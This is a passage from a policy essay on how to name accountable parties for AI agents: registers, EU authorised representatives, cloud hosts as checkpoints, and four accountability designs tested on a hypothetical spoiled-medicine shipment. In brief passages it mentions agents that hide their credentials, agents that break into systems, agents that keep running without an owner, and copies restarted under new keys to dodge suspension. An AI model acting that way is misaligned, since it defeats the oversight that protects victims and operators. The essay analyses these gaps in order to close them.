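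A simpler scheme would give agents identifiers without creating a new kind of company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, linked to information such as its safety certifications. An investigator could use it to find whom to contact. This scheme seems a better place to start, because most deployers are already companies that a victim can sue. The register could list the deployer, the agent's keys and permissions, and the person who monitors it. An owner's name alone would not be enough, since a ship's owner, for example, is often not its operator.

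Neither scheme would identify an agent that conceals its credentials. An agent that breaks into a system, as in the Hugging Face breach, is unlikely to present its registration. A register works best where an agent needs the cooperation of another party, such as a bank.

### A representative inside the EU

The EU AI Act instead requires many companies abroad to appoint someone local. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market there. The representative can be a person or a company. It must check that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keep a copy for ten years, and give the AI Office information on request. Article 22 contains a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, but the high-risk rules have been delayed, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the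 earliest.

The representative gives regulators an address and a set of documents, which is useful when the developer is on another continent, but it has no power to stop an agent. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why. Its position is stronger than a designated person's but much weaker than a master's.

There are two large gaps. First, free and open-source models are exempt from Article 54 unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Second, the representative acts for the company that supplies the model or system, while the company that runs a particular agent may be elsewhere. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further on compensation by letting a person injured by a defective product claim against the manufacturer's authorised representative, as well as the importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Because the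 representative may have to pay, it has a good reason to ask whether the manufacturer is insured.

### Could private companies act as ports?

Arbel and colleagues think registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Their proposal would require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems.

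This would turn private companies into something like ports, some more useful than others. Cloud hosts, which rent out computing power, are the most promising because every agent has to run somewhere, and a host already bills a customer and can switch off the machine. Even if the host cannot tell what software is running, it can keep a verified record of who rented the machine. Payment networks could refuse transactions from unregistered agents, but this would not stop an agent that deletes files and never buys anything.

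Large websites would find the job harder than port officials do. Officials can easily recognise a ship, but an agent such as Perplexity's shopping assistant can look like an ordinary visitor.

If a host suspends one agent, its owner can start a copy elsewhere under a new key. Detention would therefore have to cover the owner's other registrations as well, at least until someone had established what went wrong. The host should preserve the suspended agent's memory and logs, which investigators may need.

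Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly downloadable model without a cloud host. A home computer can run far fewer agents than a data centre, and those agents would still need accounts and payments to do much business. These limits would do little to prevent hacking, because an agent needs only an internet connection to attack another computer. Checks at cloud hosts would miss such agents, just as port inspectors cannot catch a ship that never visits their ports, so police would still have to find them in the usual ways.

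Amazon and Google rent out computing power and also develop AI agents. If they could decide which agents were safe, they could exclude competitors and call it a safety measure. Amazon has already tried to keep Perplexity's assistant out of its store, although it may have had good reasons.

The best reply is to limit the companies to checking whether a registration is valid and have a public authority decide whether to suspend it. The law could require the companies to accept every valid registration on equal terms, while allowing an emergency block during an attack. An agent's owner should get protections like those in regulation 27, including written reasons, a quick appeal and compensation for an invalid suspension.

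Countries would still have to decide which foreign registrations to accept. Arbel and colleagues suggest mutual recognition for countries that meet minimum standards, and using access to American markets and computing power to press the others to meet them. Authorities could also grade registers by how often their agents caused serious incidents, much as the Paris Memorandum on port state control grades ships' flags. Without some check of this kind, deployers could register wherever the rules were weakest.

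**The cost to small firms.** Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check would take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, so an agent that made 1,000 transactions a day would spend at most five minutes on them. Legal advice and audits would be a much larger burden. A software supplier could register agents on behalf of its customers, so that a bakery, for example, would not have to deal with a regulator. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

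Small firms would probably need an exemption too. The UK's ISM regulations exempt most cargo ships under 500 gross tons. A deployer could easily avoid a similar threshold by dividing one large agent into a hundred small ones, which an owner cannot do with a ship. A threshold for AI agents should therefore count everything the same owner runs, and no exemption should cover an agent with unrestricted access to other people's systems.

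## One AI agent incident under four designs

A victim can use a register to find out which company runs an agent. The victim also needs someone who can pay, and would have been better off if that someone could have prevented the loss. The hypothetical case below tests four ways of naming the accountable person or company by applying each to the same accident.

### The misdirected medicine

A Dutch medicines distributor runs 400 AI agents, one of which buys stock and books its transport. An Irish integrator built this agent on an American developer's model and hosts the agent. On a Friday afternoon in June, the agent buys refrigerated medicine worth €3 million from a manufacturer in Belgium. It books a lorry through the booking agent of a carrier in Singapore. Under the sale contract, the manufacturer bears any loss until the medicine reaches the distributor's cold store.

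The booking form has two address fields. The distributor's agent enters the company's registered address under "consignee" and the cold store under "storage site". In the distributor's systems, the consignee is the legal buyer and the storage site is where the goods should go, but in the carrier's systems, the lorry goes to the consignee and only uses the storage site if nobody is there to sign. The carrier's agent returns a confirmation in which every field matches the order.

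The registered address is an unrefrigerated warehouse for bandages and syringes. A worker signs for the pallets at 18:40 and goes home. At 19:10 a temperature sensor on one pallet sends an alert to the carrier's office in Singapore, where it is 01:10. The carrier's software files the alert without notifying anyone, because it has already recorded the delivery as complete.

On Monday, the distributor finds the pallets, which have spent the weekend in a warm warehouse. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines of 5 November 2013 on Good Distribution Practice of medicinal products* (2013), companies should be able to show that transport conditions did not compromise a medicine's quality. Nobody can show that for these pallets, so the manufacturer has to destroy the stock.

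This sort of misunderstanding is a known risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls it "semantic divergence". Two firms can use the same form but give a field such as "deadline" different meanings. Neither agent detects an error, because each acts correctly on its own reading.

Reid and colleagues also describe "diffuse causation", in which no step is decisive and investigators can attribute the harm only to all the participating agents together. That fits Friday's exchange but fits the preceding months less well, because somebody connected the two agents without checking that both firms used the address fields the same way.

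### A commander on duty

The closest equivalent of a ship's master would be a duty commander, who is in charge of all 400 agents during a shift and can suspend any of them. The commander should work for the distributor. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a model provider can't reliably know a customer's rules on where goods or data may go. The customer manages the relationship with the outside partner and decides who must approve a transfer. The integrator could switch the agent off, but it would not know which of the distributor's buildings had refrigeration.

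Suppose each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as placing an order or changing a delivery, for a total of 20,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 667 hours a day, or 84 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Reviewing a random 1% would take 6.7 hours, most of one person's shift, and would miss any particular booking 99 times out of 100.

A commander therefore can't rely mainly on reviewing actions. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start granting them without proper checks.

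Sending the commander only the riskiest actions would make more sense. If 60 bookings a day each exceeded €100,000, reviewing them would take two hours, and Friday's order would be among them. But most people in the commander's position would probably approve that order, because they would see two genuine addresses, both belonging to the distributor, and a confirmation that matched the order.

An automatic rule against sending refrigerated goods to an unrefrigerated building would also have failed, because the distributor's system recorded the cold store as the destination. To catch the error, the rule would have had to check the lorry's planned route, which only the carrier had.

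The commander's best chance to save the stock came at 19:10, when a phone call and a refrigerated van might have been enough, but the alert went to Singapore. The European Commission's guidelines call for reporting temperature problems during transport to the distributor and the recipient, but the carrier's software treated the transport as finished. Suspending the purchasing agent at that point would not have helped, because the pallets were already in the warehouse.

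The commander could not pay €3 million, so the manufacturer would still have to sue one of the companies. It would be fair to punish a commander who ignored an alert or left the post, but not one who approved an order that looked right. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" who are "formally responsible but practically powerless". A commander who had to answer for 20,000 unseen actions a day would be in that position.

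The design is also expensive. Keeping one commander on duty around the clock, all week, takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts, not counting holiday cover.

### A monitor with access to the board

A monitor modelled on the designated person would have no power over the lorry either, but could have found the problem weeks earlier. European medicines distributors already have someone suitable, because the Commission's guidelines require each one to designate a "responsible person", who should be continuously contactable and "may delegate duties but not responsibilities". This person ensures that the company maintains its quality system, and also approves outsourced work that could affect compliance. The distributor should give them the authority and resources to do this.

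The guidelines also call for distributors to show that a computerised system works before they put it into use. The responsible person could therefore have asked whether anyone had tested the purchasing agent on an order with two different addresses.

Sampling suits a monitor better than a commander because a monitor looks for patterns and does not have to catch each mistake in time. Suppose the same confusion had already sent 40 loads of ordinary supplies to the registered address, and the warehouse staff had driven them on to the right place without telling anyone. A random 1% sample would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of these bookings, and the booking would look correct on the screen. A visit to the warehouse would probably work better, since somebody there would complain about the extra driving.

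The monitor must also know which agents exist. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. The practitioners feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" without a clear human owner to switch them off. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by non-technical staff with simple tools. These agents usually ran with their creator's access rights, so a colleague who used one could see records meant only for its creator.

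Nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory of which agents existed, who owned them, where they ran and whether they were active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog". In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way.

Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products. Ten interviews can't show how common ownerless agents are, and the practitioners were describing fears more than accidents. Still, the finding about inventories is believable because it rests on the basic fact that a monitor can't warn the board about an agent nobody has listed.

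Even a complete inventory would omit the carrier's agent. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which only 17% of organisations monitored interactions between agents. At most companies, then, nobody would have been monitoring the exchange where this error arose.

The monitor would owe the manufacturer nothing. A prosecutor could charge a monitor who had never looked at the purchasing agent, and ideally could also charge a director who had rejected the monitor's warning. The design fails if the monitor finds nothing before Friday, or if the board leaves the warning until its next meeting, in September.

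### A registered and insured operator

This design, modelled on a ship's registered owner, names a company instead of a person. The distributor would register as the agent's operator and carry insurance. Of the four designs, this one is best for the manufacturer, which could claim its €3 million directly from the insurer without proving whose reading of the form was wrong.

The insurer would then try to recover the money from others. Tomašev and colleagues describe liability as following the chain of contracts. A company that suffers a loss claims from its contractor, which claims from its subcontractor. Here the insurer might claim from the carrier, or from the integrator, which might in turn claim from the model's developer.

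That last claim could fail because of the developer's standard terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service of AI coding assistants make users responsible for verifying their output. A similar term for a purchasing agent would seem reasonable here, since the model filled in the form as the distributor intended. It would be much harder to defend if the model had invented an address.

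The parties in the chain can also blame one another without any of them paying. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project. One engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames its suppliers, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." The distributor could say this about the integrator, and the integrator about the developer. With compulsory insurance, the excuse no longer matters to the manufacturer, but it still matters to the insurer.

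A bond would be a weaker substitute. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents post one before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer verifies that their actions were malicious or negligent. Both agents followed their instructions on Friday, so the manufacturer might receive nothing.

If the policy paid out at most €2 million, the manufacturer would be €1 million short unless it could still sue the other companies.

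The state could fine the distributor for running an unregistered or uninsured agent, but not for this misunderstanding. The design's main weakness is that nobody in particular has to watch the agents. An insurer could help by refusing cover until the distributor and the carrier had tested their agents together, but only if it knew enough to require such a test.

### A senior manager who must take reasonable steps

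Under a rule like the one for British banks, the distributor would name its operations director as the person in charge of purchasing and any agents that do it. The director could not have known about Friday's booking, but would have known that the agent would deal with outside carriers and could have barred it from handling refrigerated goods until it passed a joint test.

The argument afterwards would be about how well the director had prepared. Suppose one director accepted the integrator's report that the agent had passed its tests, while another asked the integrator and the carrier to run twenty trial bookings, some with two addresses, and made sure that temperature alerts reached someone who was awake. Both could still suffer the same loss, but only the first would face much risk of a penalty from a regulator. TSB's chief information officer was fined for similarly relying on a supplier's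 assurances.

Lee and colleagues suggest questions that would help such a director. Before deploying an AI system, a company should ask where the system sits in the chain of decisions, which workers will be accountable for its output, and what those workers will need. At the distributor, the last person to handle the pallets was a warehouse worker who had no instructions about refrigerated goods and who would be easy to blame if no director were named.

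The director's fine would go to the state, so the manufacturer would still need to claim compensation from a company. The regulator would also have to prove that the director's steps were inadequate, which could take years. It would have no power over the director's counterpart in Singapore, who might have been equally careless.

### One name per agent, per firm or per transaction

All four designs name someone at the distributor, but the mistake arose between two firms. A rule that covers both firms has to specify what each named person is accountable for.

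*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives each agent an owner, the human responsible for it. It separates ownership from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary permission. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that period ends, the permission lapses, but Alice still owns the agent.

This distinction is useful, but assigning one owner to each of the 400 agents would mean naming either 400 people or the same manager 400 times. Choosing an owner is harder when agents create other agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity scheme for China in which a sub-agent that shares its parent's connection to outside tools inherits the parent's link to a person. This saves paperwork, but the person could be accountable for agents they had never heard of.

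Naming only the firm is simplest for victims and still works when employees leave, but the carrier doesn't know whom to phone on a Friday evening.

Naming someone for each transaction is the most precise option. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against its company's records just before each transaction, then issuing a single-use credential. It also describes a Google payment system in which the user's signed permission applies only to the contents of a particular transaction. These checks would stop an agent from exceeding its spending limit or reusing an old permission, but not from making Friday's booking, which was within its authority. Also, no human could personally approve 20,000 transactions a day.

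A combination of designs seems best. The firm should be liable, and it should name a person for each activity, such as buying refrigerated medicine, with a rota showing who is on duty. The assignment still holds if the integrator replaces the agent or splits it into ten, because the activity continues. Each transaction record can then identify both the firm and the person on duty, without that person having to approve the transaction. Dutch law could not easily make the Singapore carrier do the same, but the distributor could require it by contract.

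### Recording the handover

According to *AI Identity* (2026), when agents delegate to other agents, no existing protocol can prove which human authorised an action three or four delegations down the chain. *HDP* (2026) proposes a digital token that names the human and states the limits of what they authorised. Each agent in the chain adds a signed entry, and any recipient can check the whole chain.

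On Monday morning, such a token would have shown who authorised the purchase and which agent accepted the delivery. It would not have shown the mistake, because nobody exceeded their authority. A handover record also has to include what each firm thinks it has agreed to.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. For Friday's booking, a fuller record might look like this:

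| Entry | Friday's booking |
|---|---|
| Time and reference | 16:02, with one booking number for both firms |
| Agents | Distributor's purchasing agent; carrier's booking agent |
| People on duty | Distributor's commander; carrier's night manager |
| Authority | One order of up to €3.5 million, valid until 18:00 |
| Task | Keep the medicine at 2–8°C and unload it only at the cold store |
| Transfer of responsibility | To the carrier at loading; to the distributor when cold-store staff sign |
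| Alerts | To both people on duty until cold-store staff sign |
| Outcome | Open until cold-store staff sign |

The entry for the task would have prevented the loss if the carrier's system had acted on it, because the entry describes the result and does not rely on the meaning of "consignee". The alerts would have given the commander a second chance to prevent it.

Both firms should sign the record and keep a copy. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the event happened. The signatures would still be useful in a dispute, because neither firm could later produce a different version of the agreement.

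A record does not give the carrier a reason to read it carefully. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. The carrier's agent would have had to take on the €3 million risk or refer the booking to a person. Accepting that risk would give the carrier good reason to find out what its customers mean by "storage site".

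Applying this to every booking would recreate the workload problem, so it should cover only costly or irreversible ones. The Commission's guidelines on medicines distribution already have a similar rule for human contractors, who should not pass work to a third party until the customer has evaluated and approved the arrangement.

### The four designs compared

The table assumes that each design operates alone, without the shared record or the firebreak.

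| | Duty commander | Monitor | Registered operator | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is named** | Shift supervisor at the distributor | Distributor's responsible person | The distributor itself | Distributor's operations director |
| **What they could have known** | That a €3 million order was under way | That earlier loads had gone to the wrong building | That it had no joint test with the carrier | That the agent would deal with outside carriers |
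| **What they could have stopped** | The order, but not the lorry | Nothing directly; could have warned the board | The agent's use, if the insurer insisted on a test | The agent's launch |
| **Who pays the manufacturer** | Whichever company it can sue successfully | Whichever company it can sue successfully | The distributor's insurer, up to the policy limit | Whichever company it can sue successfully |
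| **Who can be punished** | A commander who ignores an alert | A monitor who does not monitor; ideally, a director who rejects a warning | A company without registration or insurance | A director who did not take reasonable steps |
| **Where it fails** | Too many actions, and the alert goes to another firm | Too slow for a Friday evening, and the board may not act | Pays for the loss but gives nobody the job of preventing it | Acts mostly before launch or years after the loss |
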